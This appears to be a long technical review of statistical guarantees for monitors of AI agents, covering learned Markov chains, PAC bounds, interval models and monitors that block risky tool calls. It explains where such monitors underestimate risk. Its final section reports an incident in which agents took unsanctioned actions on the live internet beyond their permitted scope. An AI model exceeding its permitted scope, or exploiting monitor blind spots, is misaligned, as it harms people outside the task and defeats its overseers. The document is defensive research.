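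A bound on the error in the risk computed at the start of a run does not give a useful bound on the error in the risk computed later. Suppose that in one run out of 20 the car meets an oncoming vehicle while turning, that half of these meetings end in a collision, and that no other collisions occur. The true risk at the start is 2.5%. Now suppose the learned chain has the right probability for the meeting but the wrong probability of a collision after it. If that second probability is zero in the chain, the computed risk at the start is zero, and if it is 100%, the computed risk at the start is 5%. Both are well within 0.1 of the true risk. The fallback's guarantee therefore holds even for a chain in which the meeting is harmless, although that is when the monitor is most needed.

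The guarantee allows larger errors in the estimated risk of states that fewer runs reach. If half of all runs pass through a state, an error of 0.2 in its risk changes the risk at the start by 0.1. If only one run in ten does, even an error of 1 changes the risk at the start by just 0.1, so an ε of 0.1 allows any error in that state.

The data also include few examples of the situation that matters, a meeting with an oncoming vehicle. About nine of the 185 traces would contain one. If five of those nine ended in a collision, the exact 95% interval for the collision risk in that state would run from 21% to 86%.

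The proof of Theorem 3 does not solve this problem. Bazille and colleagues note that the match between the chain's risk and the share of failed traces does not generally hold for other states in the original traces. For example, in one trace a car approaches a junction fast, enters it and collides, while in another it approaches slowly, enters the junction and arrives safely. The learned chain has a 50% collision risk at the junction, and therefore also from the fast approach, although the only trace with a fast approach ended in a collision. From the start, the chain's risk and the share of failed traces are both 50%. If the junction state contains everything that affects what happens next, pooling the two traces is correct, but it does not give the fast approach a PAC bound.

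The guarantee for the fallback therefore does not apply to the number the monitor compares with its threshold. This is an inference from Theorem 3, and neither paper proves it.

A separate count for each state would give the missing guarantee. The designer takes all traces that visit the state and counts how many end in a violation after the first visit. If the Markov assumption holds, the part of each trace after that visit is a fresh run from the state, so the plain-count formula applies, with the number of these traces as the sample size. To cover ten states together with a δ of 0.05, each count uses a δ of 0.005 and needs 300 traces. The car meets an oncoming vehicle in one run out of 20, so 300 traces of that state require about 6,000 recorded runs. This calculation doesn't use the conditioning number.

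In a simulator, the designer could also start runs at the meeting with the oncoming vehicle and would then need only 300 runs for that state. But an abstract state covers many distances, speeds and positions, and the designer would have to sample them in the proportions found in ordinary runs. If the starting positions were all unusually close to the oncoming vehicle, the designer would overestimate the risk.

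### Two decimal places and calibration

In the 2025 version of the paper, Wang and colleagues try to explain why the risk with nothing ahead is higher for the nearly stationary car (47.15%) than for the moving one (41.58%). They suggest that hidden objects may account for the high risk at low speed, and that more confident driving on a clear road may reduce the danger somewhat. Thirty traces are too few to support this interpretation. Even if all 30 had passed through the nearly stationary state and 14 of them (46.7%) had ended in a collision, the exact 95% interval would run from about 28% to 66%.

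With separate counts, each state would need about 610 runs before a difference of 5.6 percentage points exceeded the usual 95% margin of error. A learned chain may need fewer, because the car switches between the two states and the estimates of their risks use much of the same data. The chain still could not show that speed causes the difference, since a car may be standing still because something has already gone wrong. The two decimal places come from solving equations whose coefficients are ratios of small counts, and they do not indicate how accurate the result is.

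Wang and colleagues also describe the monitor's predictions as "well-calibrated". Predictions are calibrated if events given a 45% probability happen about 45% of the time. Testing this would require collecting new runs, finding the moments when the computed risk was near 45%, and checking whether about 45% of those runs ended in a violation. The driving results consist of warning times, detection rates and false-alarm rates, which don't measure calibration. A monitor could have excellent warning times even if every risk were 20 points too high, provided the operator adjusted the threshold.

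The false-alarm rates do allow a limited check of the monitor's calibration. If the monitor is calibrated, at least half of the runs in which the risk rises above 50% must end in a violation. Suppose that 57 out of 100 runs end safely. A false-alarm rate of 75% at this threshold means that about 43 of the safe runs set off an alarm. At least 43 other runs with an alarm must then have ended in a violation, which is all the remaining runs. If fewer than 43% of runs ended in a violation, the reported rate would be incompatible with calibration.

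The test scenarios may well meet this condition, because Wang and colleagues took them from a collection that an earlier tool had built by searching for violations. Ordinary traffic would not meet it. If one run in a hundred ended in a violation, a calibrated monitor that raises an alarm when the estimated risk reaches 50% would do so in at most about 1% of the safe runs.

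## A program-repair agent modelled while it works

The designers of the household and driving monitors learned their chains before putting the agents to work. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes a tool that learns its model while the agent works and keeps revising it. The example is RepairAgent, which uses a language model to fix software bugs. RepairAgent moves through stages such as understanding the bug, collecting information and trying a fix. It has 14 tools, including one that searches the code base and one that writes a fix.

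### From tool calls to a model

The developer lists the agent's possible states by hand in a configuration file and adds a line to the agent's code that logs every tool call, with the states before and after it. A process running alongside the agent counts these transitions and updates the model's probabilities. It periodically passes the model to the model checker Storm, a program that computes exact answers to formal questions about a model. AgentGuard displays the answers and can raise an alert when one of them crosses a limit.

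The model is a Markov decision process (MDP), which adds actions to a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each state s and action a, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to each state s′. Koohestani's definition also includes a reward for each transition and a discount factor that gives later rewards less weight. The actions here are tool calls. The MDP includes the probability that the tests pass once the agent runs them, but not the probability that the agent runs them. The chance of success therefore depends on a strategy, a rule for choosing an action in each state.

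AgentGuard uses Storm to compute the maximum probability of success, the minimum expected number of cycles until the task ends, and the maximum probability that the agent never writes a fix. The first value is the probability of success under the best possible strategy, which may not be the agent's, but Koohestani treats it as a prediction of how likely a fix is. In Koohestani's example, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code base 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If searching the code base led to a successful fix in 40% of cases and looking for similar calls did so in 80%, the agent would succeed half the time. Storm would return 80%, the success rate if the agent always looked for similar calls.

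The answer to the query about never writing a fix is wrong in the other direction. If the agent could repeat one search forever without leaving its current state, a strategy that does so never writes a fix, and the answer is 100% however the agent actually behaves. To get the agent's own probabilities, the developer would have to add the counted tool choices to the model, which turns the MDP back into a Markov chain.

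### Estimates without intervals

Koohestani calls AgentGuard's outputs "quantitative guarantees", but they are estimates without confidence intervals. Koohestani also doesn't state how many traces the estimates require or report any measurements of their accuracy. A frequency of 75% could come from three choices out of four, where the exact 95% confidence interval is 19% to 99%, or from 75 out of 100, where it is 65% to 83%.

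The expected number of cycles can be even less certain. If two of ten attempted fixes succeed, the estimate is five attempts per success. The exact interval for the success probability runs from 2.5% to 56%, so the expected number of attempts could be from 1.8 to 40. An operator who stops the agent because the estimate exceeds a limit of four attempts may be stopping one that needs only two on average.

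Taking the maximum over strategies also favours tools with little data. If the agent has used a tool once in a given state and it led to a fix, the tool's estimated success probability there is 100%, and so is the maximum probability of success from that state. The exact interval for one success in one attempt runs from 2.5% to 100%.

Because AgentGuard recomputes its answers as data come in, a bound would have to hold at every check. One way to do this is to allow the check after run n a failure probability of δ/(n(n + 1)), so that the total is at most δ over any number of checks. For a count of successful runs with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this raises the number of runs needed from 185 for a single check to 861.

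An estimate without an error bound can still usefully describe the recorded runs. It can show a developer that the agent keeps returning to the same search, or which tool to examine first, but it cannot support a claim that the probability of failure is below some limit.

Adding intervals to a learned model is not difficult. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, which fits a Markov chain to agent traces and gives a 95% interval for every transition probability. In one example, an agent's estimated chance of succeeding directly from the state "retry" is 3.4%, with an interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. Like a PAC bound, these intervals cover only sampling error.

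### Learning the states from traces

Hand-written states take work and may become outdated when the developer changes the agent. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) derives the states from traces instead. At each tool call, it saves a snapshot of selected variables, such as the number of files written or whether the tests have passed. It then builds a decision tree that divides the snapshots by yes-or-no questions about these variables. Each leaf is an abstract state.

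Each split in the tree uses the question that makes the agent's next tool easiest to predict. Entropy measures unpredictability, and is one bit when two tools are equally likely and zero when the next tool is certain. Suppose the agent reads a file after 50 of 100 snapshots and writes one after the other 50. The question "has the agent written any files yet?" divides the snapshots into two groups of 50, and the agent's next step is a read in 45 of one group and a write in 45 of the other. This reduces the entropy from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a gain of 0.53 bits. The tree stops dividing a group when no question gains enough.

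This criterion doesn't need labels for good and bad outcomes, but it can miss differences in risk. If the agent calls the same tool in two situations and only one is dangerous, the criterion gives the tree no basis for separating them. Koohestani and colleagues mention the alternative of dividing snapshots by whether the run later ended in a violation.

TriCEGAR is named after counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, a method for correcting states that are too coarse. The model checker looks for a path through the model that breaks a safety rule, and the tool then searches the recorded traces for that path. If no trace contains it, the tool assumes the path exists only because different situations were merged into one state, and it splits the state where the path departs from the traces. In the earlier example of two cars at a junction, the learned chain allows a slow approach followed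 by a collision, which neither trace contains, so refinement would split the junction state by speed.

If used for a safety monitor, this procedure would tend to underestimate risk. A path that occurs in 1% of runs is missing from 37% of sets of 100 traces, and in those cases the tool would treat it as an artefact. The procedure also stops as soon as the model satisfies the safety rule, so it keeps revising models that overestimate danger but not those that underestimate it.

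Koohestani and colleagues have not yet implemented the refinement. Their prototype builds the tree, counts transitions without smoothing and uses Storm to compute the maximum probability of success and the minimum probability of failure, which are both best cases. With the two repair tools above, the minimum probability of failure is 20% although the agent fails half the time, so an alert set at 30% would not trigger.

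Koohestani and colleagues tried the prototype on a simple agent that reads and writes files. They generated 1,000 ordinary traces from random file operations and 1,000 with planted anomalies, such as extremely long runs or an unusual ratio of reads to writes. The prototype multiplies the transition probabilities along a run and flags the run if the product is unusually low. It detected anomalies in length and in the ratio but also raised many false alarms about the ratio, though they give no rates.

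They suspect that some abstract states are too general. The formula may also be at fault, because it uses the probability of each outcome given the tool but not the probability that the agent chooses the tool, so fifty reads in a row can look normal if each has its usual result. The experiment tests whether the model can recognise unusual runs, not whether its success and failure probabilities are accurate.

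### One abstract state, two kinds of run

Both tools rely on the Markov assumption, which requires the abstract state to contain everything in the past that affects what happens next. RepairAgent's state "trying a fix" may be the same on the first attempt and the fifth, but by the fifth its language model has processed four failed patches and their error messages.

In the 2025 version of Wang and colleagues' paper, a household agent has a computed risk of 0.34 once a fork is inside the microwave. Suppose, for illustration, that the user wants the fork heated in half of these runs, where the risk is 0.68, and doesn't want it heated in the other half, where the risk is zero. The abstract state records the fork but not the request, so both kinds of run get the same estimate of 0.34. That estimate is correct as an average over all the runs, but it is 0.34 too low when the user wants the fork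 heated and 0.34 too high when the user doesn't.

More traces do not remove this error. With 18,445 runs that reach this state, a plain count gives an ε of 0.01 at a δ of 0.05, and an interval from about 0.33 to 0.35. The bound is correct, because the true share of such runs that end badly is 0.34. But a monitor that halts the agent when the risk exceeds 0.5 would never act, even in the runs with a risk of 0.68. If the operator lowered the threshold to 0.3, the monitor would also halt all the harmless runs. Wang and colleagues exclude this kind of error from their guarantee.

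Real agent traces show the same effect. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) recorded 357 runs of an agent on 40 office and programming tasks in a simulated environment. Each state combines the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. They group the 60 combinations into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated.

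With all tasks pooled, an agent at the mild level had a 46.3% risk of a violation within five steps. That risk was 85.1% for communication tasks alone and below 5% for system administration and debugging. The pooled model even gave the critical level a lower risk, 29.5%, than the mild one, partly because the mild level occurred disproportionately in communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation.

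The size of these risks depends partly on the labels. The classifier can detect that the agent sent an email after reading sensitive data, but not whether the agent had removed the data from the message, so some of the recorded violations may have been harmless. Pooling is still a problem, because a pooled model assigns the same risk to tasks whose outcomes differ greatly under the same labels.

### Predictions from one and two previous states

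A designer can test the Markov assumption by predicting the next state twice, once from the current state alone and once from the current state and the one before it. If the assumption holds, adding the earlier state doesn't change the true probabilities. For the errand robot, the test would compare visits to *start* on a fresh task with visits after returning from *hazard*. The robot steps out on 10% of the fresh-task visits and 60% of the visits after *hazard*, so the assumption fails.

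A designer needs enough examples of both kinds to detect this. The robot returns from *hazard* to *start* about 37 times in 1,000 traces but only about once in 30 traces, so a designer with 30 traces could not distinguish the two probabilities.

Since a model that uses two states has more probabilities to adjust, it always fits the recorded data at least as well. TraceToChain corrects for this with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which compares the improvement in fit with the number of added probabilities:

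Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the logarithms of the probability that each model gives to the recorded transitions, and k₁ and k₂ are the numbers of adjustable probabilities in each model. A positive Δ favours the model that uses only the current state. With five intermediate states and two final outcomes, that model has 30 adjustable probabilities and the larger one has up to 150. With all 150, the larger model must improve the log-probability by more than 120 to be preferred. A short recording may not allow such an improvement even if the agent's history matters a lot, so a positive Δ from few traces is weak evidence for the Markov assumption.

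*Measuring the Unmeasurable* reports tests on simulated data with a known right answer. On 15 sets of traces in which the next state depended on the last two, the AIC rejected the simpler model every time. A second test, which compares only how long successful runs took, never rejected it. A chain can reproduce how long successful runs take and still be wrong about individual states, so checking a monitor only by its overall results can miss these errors.

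Another check multiplies the table of one-step probabilities by itself and compares the result with the recorded two-step transitions. A chain learned from many traces of the errand-running robot predicts that the robot goes from *hazard* to *start* and straight back to *hazard* with a probability of about 3.5%, but the robot does so 18% of the time. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) applies this check to states inferred from the outputs of reasoning models, language models that work through intermediate steps before answering. The chains matched the two-step transitions better than they did after the data was shuffled. This is weak evidence, since a chain can do so and still miss much of the influence of earlier states. In most runs, a second test, similar to the AIC, favoured a model that uses only one previous state.

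The evidence from agents that use tools is less favourable to the Markov assumption. Dhodapkar and Pishori correctly predicted which of their five levels came next in 75.3% of cases from one state, 81.6% from two and 83.6% from three. A statistical test rejected the assumption (p < 0.001). *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) found a similar pattern in conversations with language models, where the latest turn had the strongest influence but turns two and three steps back still had some.

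Dhodapkar and Pishori found that a monitor using two states gave no better warnings than one using a single state. Both detected 94.7% of violations in 72 test traces and raised false alarms in 11.8% of the safe traces. This is good evidence that one state is enough for an alarm at their threshold, but not that the computed risks are accurate. An alarm depends only on whether the risk crosses the threshold. With a threshold of 50%, correcting a risk from 85% to 70% would not change the alarm, although the 15-point difference would exceed an ε of 0.1.

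These comparisons might not reveal the problem with the fork. If the agent picks up the fork and puts it in the microwave in the same way whatever the user wants, the previous states contain no information about the request. Predictions from two states are then no better than predictions from one, so the assumption passes the test.

Running each task twice would help show whether something is missing from the state, though the designer would still have to find out what. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* includes a theorem on repeated runs that share a hidden condition, and the same reasoning applies to accidents. If every run had an independent 0.34 risk of an accident, both runs would have one in 0.34², or 11.6%, of pairs. If the two runs share a user whose wishes make the risk either 0.68 or zero, with equal probability, the figure is half of 0.68², or 23.1%. In 200 pairs, that is about 46 double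 accidents instead of 23.

### What finer states cost

Adding the missing fact to the abstract state fixes this, but each new true-or-false fact can double the number of states and halve the visits to each. Dhodapkar and Pishori had 2,375 transitions from 285 training traces. The table shows how many of these transitions each state would get as the states become finer, if the agent visited all of them equally often. The error is the ε from the plain-count formula for a single transition probability at δ = 0.05.

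| What the state records | Number of states | Visits per state | Error | Traces needed for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current risk level | 5 | 475 | 0.06 | 111 |
| Current and previous level | 25 | 95 | 0.14 | 555 |
| Current combination of data, tool and reversibility | 60 | 40 | 0.22 | 1,332 |
| Current and previous combination | 3,600 | 0.7 | above 1 | 79,920 |

Fewer traces are needed because some of the pairs cannot occur: an agent that has read confidential data cannot return to a state where it has not. But agents visit the remaining states unevenly, so the rare ones need many more traces than the table indicates. The table also gives errors only for single transitions, and the error in the computed risk can be larger.

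Dhodapkar and Pishori estimate that about 200 traces are enough for a reliable model with five levels, because the share of correct predictions stops rising at around 74%. That share is insensitive to the probabilities of the transitions that matter most for safety. An agent at the mild level stays there with probability 74% and goes directly to a violation with probability 13%. The best prediction is that it stays, and that would not change if the probability of a violation were 5% or 25%. The predictions could therefore stop improving while the risk estimate was still poor.

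Whether a finer state is worth using depends on how much the added fact changes the risk. With 185 visits to the state with the fork in the microwave, the plain-count formula gives an ε of 0.1. Splitting those visits by the user's request leaves about 92 in each group and raises ε to 0.14, but it removes an error of 0.34. Splitting them by the colour of the plate raises ε by the same amount without removing any error.

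A designer who uses the same traces to choose the states and to estimate the probabilities may mistake chance differences for real ones. The PAC theorems assume that the states are known before counting begins, so they do not apply to a decision tree grown from the counted traces. Using half of the traces to choose the states and the other half to estimate the probabilities would meet this assumption. But it would leave half as many visits per state, so an ε of 0.14 would become 0.2.

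## Models with a range of transition probabilities

AgentGuard and TriCEGAR report risks without error margins, and a PAC bound based on the conditioning number B can require far more data than anyone can record. An alternative is an interval model, which has a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability. The designer computes the lowest and highest risk of any chain within those limits.

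### Best and worst risk inside the intervals

Suppose a run goes from *start* to *hazard* with probability between 0.1 and 0.3, then from *hazard* to *unsafe* with probability between 0 and 0.45, and cannot return to *start*. The risk is the product of the two probabilities, so it lies between 0.1 × 0 = 0 and 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135. An interval as wide as 0 to 0.45 is normal when data are scarce. For example, six visits to *hazard* without reaching *unsafe* give an exact 95% interval from 0 to 0.46. A chain learned from the same six visits without smoothing would give a risk of zero.

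If a state has several successors, their probabilities must also sum to one. Suppose the household robot steps out of the kitchen with probability 0.05 to 0.15, and the intervals in *hazard* are 0.1 to 0.3 for *unsafe*, 0.2 to 0.4 for *start* and 0.4 to 0.6 for *done*. The worst case sets *unsafe* to its maximum of 0.3 and *done* to its minimum of 0.4, which leaves 0.3 for *start*. Solving the two risk equations then gives a risk of 4.7% from *start* and 31.4% from *hazard*. In the best case, the risks are 0.5% and 10.2%. For larger models, a program finds the worst-case and best-case risks by repeatedly updating the limits on each state's risk from those of its successors.

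This gives a monitor the range it needs for every state, and the designer doesn't have to calculate B. In the system that leaves its state with probability 0.00001 in each direction, an interval of 0.000005 to 0.000015 for each exit gives a computed risk between 0.25 and 0.75. The range is wide but contains the true value of 0.5. Narrowing it to between 0.4 and 0.6 would typically take around 14 million visits with exact intervals, compared with 140 billion in the theorem by Bazille and colleagues.

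*Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculation to all LTL properties and derives guarantees for intervals learned from samples. This is compatible with the proof that no learning method can meet a PAC bound for every LTL formula. If the intervals contain the true transition probabilities, the calculated range contains the true probability of any formula, but for a long enough formula that range may run from almost zero to almost one.

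### Sharing δ among the intervals

The computed range is correct if every interval contains its true probability. The usual method applies a union bound and gives each of N intervals an error probability of δ/N. In the two-step example, a δ of 0.05 leaves 0.025 for each interval. The six accident-free visits to *hazard* then give an upper limit of 0.52 instead of 0.46.

Splitting δ across N transitions adds little to the error by itself, because N enters the plain-count formula through a logarithm. With 100 visits and a δ of 0.05, the error is 0.14 for a single transition and 0.23 when δ is split across a thousand. The larger problem is that a thousand transitions rarely get 100 visits each.

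The worst case also assumes that all the estimates are wrong in the same direction. Suppose a run passes through ten states, each with an estimated 2% chance of an accident and an interval from 1% to 3%. The estimated total risk is 18.3%, with a range of 9.6% to 26.3%. If the ten sampling errors are independent, the estimated total would usually be within about three percentage points of the true value. The interval model is therefore much more cautious than you would expect from its stated δ.

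*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares an interval model with bounds computed directly from whole runs. In a larger version of its test environment, the interval bounds became substantially more conservative, while the direct bounds stayed about as close to the measured safety. The paper attributes this to the confidence budget being split among more transitions. That is probably only part of the explanation, because an interval's width depends only logarithmically on its share of the budget.

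### Simulating until the range is narrow enough

*PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger, 2019) presents an algorithm that collects its own data and bounds the highest probability of reaching a target under any strategy in an MDP. It also handles games in which an opponent tries to prevent the target from being reached. A Markov chain is an MDP with one action per state, so for a Markov chain the algorithm bounds the risk of reaching the target.

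Each round starts with a batch of simulated runs, 10,000 in the experiments, which favour the actions that look best so far. The algorithm then computes a cautious lower limit for each transition probability, the observed frequency minus

c = √(ln(1/δ_T) / (2n))

where n is the number of visits and δ_T is the share of the error budget for that transition. These lower limits add up to less than one. For the lower end of the range, the algorithm treats the missing probability as if it never led to the target, and for the upper end as if it always did. If the range is still wider than ε, another round begins.

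In an example from the paper, a state leads to the target or to a dead end, each with probability 0.5. Of five visits, one led to the target and four to the dead end. With δ_T = 0.1, c is 0.48, so the lower limit for the dead end is 0.32 and the probability of reaching the target is at most 0.68. After 500 visits, the range is about 0.1 wide. An earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would need more than a billion steps before its first update.

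The algorithm checks its result after every round, so it also has to share δ among the rounds. The first round gets δ/2, the next δ/4, and so on, which keeps the total below δ.

### The price of a smallest probability

A run that keeps circling among the same few states may be stuck there for good, or it may leave after a million more steps. No finite recording is enough to tell which if the exit probability may be arbitrarily small. One solution is to know the support, meaning which transitions have nonzero probability. Ashok and colleagues' main algorithm instead requires a lower bound p_min on the system's nonzero transition probabilities. The chance of missing an exit in n visits is then at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ, and the algorithm rules out an exit once this bound falls below δ_T.

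With a p_min of 0.01, 300 visits to a state are enough for an error probability of 5%, because a successor with probability 0.01 stays unseen in 300 visits about 4.9% of the time. A successor with probability 0.00001 requires about 300,000 visits for the same error probability. Some transitions in Wang and colleagues' driving models are even rarer. At ten steps a second, 300,000 visits take more than eight hours of driving in a single abstract state.

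Splitting the error budget δ raises the required number of visits further. A p_min of 0.00001 allows up to 100,000 successors per state, and the algorithm reserves part of δ for each. With eight states and a δ of 0.05, it would need about 1.7 million visits to each state, even if it ran for only one round.

Ashok and colleagues consider a known lower bound on the transition probabilities, p_min, a light assumption in many realistic settings, such as chemical reaction networks, where the reaction rates are typically known. The assumption is much harder to justify for an agent that runs on a language model, because nobody can list the smallest probabilities of its actions. A wrong value can invalidate the result. Suppose a customer-service agent leaks private data with probability 0.001 per reply and otherwise waits for the next customer. If it runs indefinitely, its true risk of a leak is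 100%. If a designer sets p_min to 0.01 and records 300 replies, there is a 74% chance that the recording contains no leak, in which case the algorithm will report an upper limit of zero on the risk.

They tested the effect of the missing knowledge by running the algorithm on 16 combinations of a model and a property, for up to 30 minutes each, once with only p_min and once also with the number of successors of every state and action. The table gives the width of the final range for four of the systems.

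| System | States | Number of successors known | Only p_min known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address assignment | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| Consensus protocol | 272 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| Wireless network | 2,954 | 0 | 0.867 |
| Dining philosophers | 956 | 0 | 1 |

With the successors known, the range was narrower than 0.01 in 15 of the 16 cases. With only p_min, it was narrower than 0.1 in six cases, and in five it still ran from zero to one. Observed frequencies can never produce an exact answer, so in the eight cases where the range had zero width, the result must follow from which transitions exist, whatever their probabilities. These cases are little evidence of how quickly the algorithm would narrow down a risk of, say, 2%.

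### Fewer samples for the same range

Ashok and colleagues compute their intervals from the same kind of inequality as the plain-count formula, which makes the intervals wider than necessary for rare events. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) recommends either the exact interval or a corrected version of the standard Wilson score interval. The exact interval is the narrower of these when the probability is close to zero or one. If ten transitions share a δ of 0.05 and one of them never occurred in 100 visits, the upper limit on its probability is 17% with the inequality and 5.8% with the exact interval.

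Examining the graph of the model also saves budget. A state with one successor needs no interval, and a state with two needs only one, because the second probability is one minus the first. If the agent can move at will among a group of states, the probabilities inside the group do not affect the highest chance of reaching the target, so only the probabilities of leaving the group need estimating. Together, these changes reduced the number of samples needed by up to a factor of 100. They work on any fixed set of traces, so an operator can apply them to existing logs.

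When the algorithm can collect more data, its proof must also allow for repeated checks. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found that most published methods of this type reuse the whole δ in every round, which invalidates their proofs. Ashok and colleagues avoid this error by halving δ each round, but this is more cautious than necessary because it treats each round as a new chance to go wrong, although most of the data are the same as in the round before.

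A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size. With probability at least 1 − δ, all of them contain the true value. The algorithm can therefore check after any visit without setting aside a share of δ for each check. Kueffner and colleagues also test limits on the average risk of a state's successors without estimating the individual transition probabilities. Their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous best, but it still requires the support or a p_min.

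### Intervals that follow a changing system

All of these guarantees assume that the transition probabilities stay fixed during data collection. *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Parker and colleagues, 2022) presents a method intended to find a good strategy even when the probabilities change. The user can stop at any time and compute the strategy with the best worst-case result within the current intervals.

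They compare PAC intervals with what they call linearly updating intervals. Each of these starts almost as wide as possible, from 0.0001 to 0.9999, and has a weight n, as if it rested on n earlier visits. After N new visits, of which k took the transition, each limit becomes

new limit = (n × old limit + k) / (n + N)

The initial weight is 10 if the new frequencies fit the old intervals and 5 if they do not, so contradictory data move the intervals faster. The weight then grows by N with each update.

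Meggendorfer and colleagues point out that such intervals preclude a PAC guarantee. An interval updated once with 1,000 visits is about one percentage point wide. For a transition with a true probability of 0.5, the observed frequency typically misses by more than that, and the interval contains the true value only about 22% of the time. The width shrinks as 1/N, faster than the sampling error, which shrinks as 1/√N.

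To make its PAC intervals cover the whole model, the paper's printed formula divides the half-width of each interval by the number of transitions. It should divide the error probability by that number instead. With ten transitions, 100 visits and an error probability of 0.01, the formula gives a half-width of 0.016, but the guarantee requires 0.195.

To test adaptation, Suilen and colleagues used a chain of 30 states in which the learner must reach the far end. One action advances with probability 0.95 and otherwise sends the learner back to the beginning. Another has the two probabilities reversed, and a third advances half the time. They swapped the probabilities after 100 to 100,000 traces, which made the best action the worst. They also capped the weight of old data. Only the linearly updating intervals led to the best strategy both before and after the change, and a lower cap made recovery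 faster. They left PAC intervals out of this experiment because a PAC guarantee is meaningless once the underlying probabilities change.

The experiment measured the quality of the strategy, which can recover long before the intervals are accurate. Suppose a transition occurs in 10 of 100 visits, the system changes, and the transition then occurs in 50 of the next 100. Without a cap on the weight, the interval is 9% to 18% after the first 100 visits and 29% to 34% after the next 100. The second interval contains neither the old probability nor the new one. With the weight capped at 20, the second interval is 43% to 45%, which is closer to the new probability but still too low. Such an interval can be good enough for a learner that only has to choose between actions, but a monitor that displays it as the range of the risk would mislead its operator.

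### Leaks when tool errors may be linked

Intervals express uncertainty about each probability, but a risk can also depend on how events are related. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that an agent has violated a security policy without assuming that events are independent. Its monitor intercepts each tool call before it runs, works out from the calls so far how the new one could break the policy, and blocks it if the highest possible risk exceeds a threshold. The method doesn't involve learning a Markov chain.

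In the main example, an agent redacts file A, merges the result with file B and sends the merged file to an outside vendor. File A contains sensitive data with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. Sensitive data leaks if file B contains any, or if file A does and the redaction fails. If the three events are independent, the probability of a leak through file A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the overall probability of a leak is 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272.

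The worst case is higher, at 30%. It occurs if the redaction fails only on sensitive files, which raises the probability of the first route to 10%, and only when B is harmless, so that the two routes never overlap. A monitor that blocks at 30% would stop the transfer if it used the worst case, but allow it if it assumed independence. The difference can be much larger. If the agent redacts the same file twice, the chance that both attempts fail is 1% under independence, but a tool that overlooks a name the first time will probably overlook it again, so the true figure may be 10%.

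The exact worst case comes from a linear program, an optimisation over every possible combination of true and false facts. Thirty facts have more than a billion combinations, so the monitor uses an approximation that tracks only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues prove that the approximation is never lower than the exact worst case, which is what "sound" means in their title. Budde and colleagues instead use "sound" to mean that a confidence level holds for every true probability.

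The tests of the monitor covered 197 traces of shell commands and 377 traces of agents using other tools, leaving out tasks too large for the exact calculation. An action counted as a violation if its exact worst-case risk was above the threshold, so the tests did not involve actual leaks. The table shows the share of violations that each method blocked in the shell-command traces. In one of the two columns for independence, the calculation draws each input probability at random from its permitted range, and in the other it uses the upper end of that range.

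| Threshold | Sound bound | Independence, random inputs | Independence, upper ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 60.0% | 95.8% |
| 50% | 100% | 70.2% | 83.0% |
| 80% | 100% | 63.6% | 93.9% |

The 100% follows from the proof, since a bound that is never too low cannot miss a violation defined this way. The low rate of unnecessary blocking is more informative. In the two sets of agent traces, at least 98% of the actions the approximation blocked were violations by the exact calculation. The approximation took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. The last column also suggests that, at thresholds of 20% and 80%, most of the shortfall in the middle column comes from the lower input probabilities rather than the independence assumption.

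This method needs statistics like those of the earlier ones to estimate its input probabilities. The paper proposes running each tool on labelled examples and taking the upper end of an exact confidence interval for its failure rate. In the experiments with agent traces, however, Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the probabilities at random, so the results show how well the calculation works but don't measure the risk of any real agent. A designer who measures several tools must also divide δ among them, because with ten separate 95% limits, the chance that at least one is too low could be as high as 50%.

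The bound is therefore guaranteed only if the failure rates hold for the files the agent handles and the rules correctly describe what each tool does to sensitive data. Writing such a rule is feasible for copying a file but hard for a script that the agent has just written. The bound also becomes uninformative in long runs that combine many sources. If an agent merges ten files, each with a 10% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case chance that the merged file is sensitive is 100%, whereas it would be 65% if the files were independent.

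Solko-Breslin and colleagues also assume that attackers cannot influence how often the tools fail. If an attacker could make the redaction in the example fail every time, the probability of a leak would be at least 90%, but the monitor would still compute 30%.

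## Counting whole runs without a model

A tester who has no reliable model of an agent can still label each complete run safe or unsafe and calculate an exact confidence interval for the share of unsafe runs. This method needs no Markov assumption.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran agents on a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. AISI's *Incident Report* states that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Staff counted 19 such actions and found no evidence of real-world harm.

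Ten of 122 is 8.2%, with an exact 95% interval from about 4% to 15%. If the runs were independent, that interval would be a valid bound for new runs with the same mix of models, on the same two simulated networks and under the same conditions. Those conditions were unusual, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the permitted scope. The interval does not cover the same models with their filters on.

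The 122 runs also combine seven models. AISI attributes two of the actions to one run of GPT-5.6 Sol and the other 17 to Mythos 5, so the remaining nine runs with these actions were runs of Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Exact 95% interval |
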